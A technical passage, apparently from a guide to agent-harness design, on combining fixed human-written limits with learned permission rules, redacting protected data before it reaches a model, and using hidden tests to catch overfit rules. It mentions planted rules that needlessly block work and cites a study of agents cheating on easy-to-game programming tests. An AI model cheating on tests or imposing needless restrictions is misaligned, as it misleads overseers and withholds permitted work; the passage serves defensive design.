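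Fixed limits protect the owner when both the evidence and the approver fail. The harness can ask the human-written limits and the learned rules for separate verdicts, and follow the stricter one:

```python
def decide(call):
    return strictest(fixed_limits(call), learned_rules(call))
```

Learned rules can't loosen anything, so if the fixed limits require the agent to ask before replacing anything in the finance folder, no learned rule can remove that requirement. The exemption for `exports/nightly` therefore has to be in the fixed limits too.

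In Lee and Lee's tests, protected data in trade documents reached the model in all 105 cases when only a prompt required its protection, and in none when a program first removed the fields containing it. But in seven harder cases, the same data also appeared outside those fields, for example in free text, and the program missed it every time because fixed limits cover only what somebody thought to name. Fixed limits also can't stop a planted rule from blocking useful work, so a person still has to look for needless restrictions.

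Hidden tests can catch rules that only fit the visible tests. If the writer has seen only attacks on `ledger.xlsx`, a hidden attack on `payroll.csv` will show whether the rule protects anything else. But hidden tests aren't enough by themselves. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems that were easy to cheat on and compared ways of detecting the cheating. It hid a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agents. A language model judge was very good at spotting clear cases, and the hidden tests added little.

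Hidden tests also become less reliable with repeated use, even if the rule writer never sees them, because keeping whichever edit scores best gradually fits the rules to those tests. The harness should therefore use one set of tests to choose between edits and save another for the final comparison. The rule writer should see neither the tasks nor the judge's reasons.
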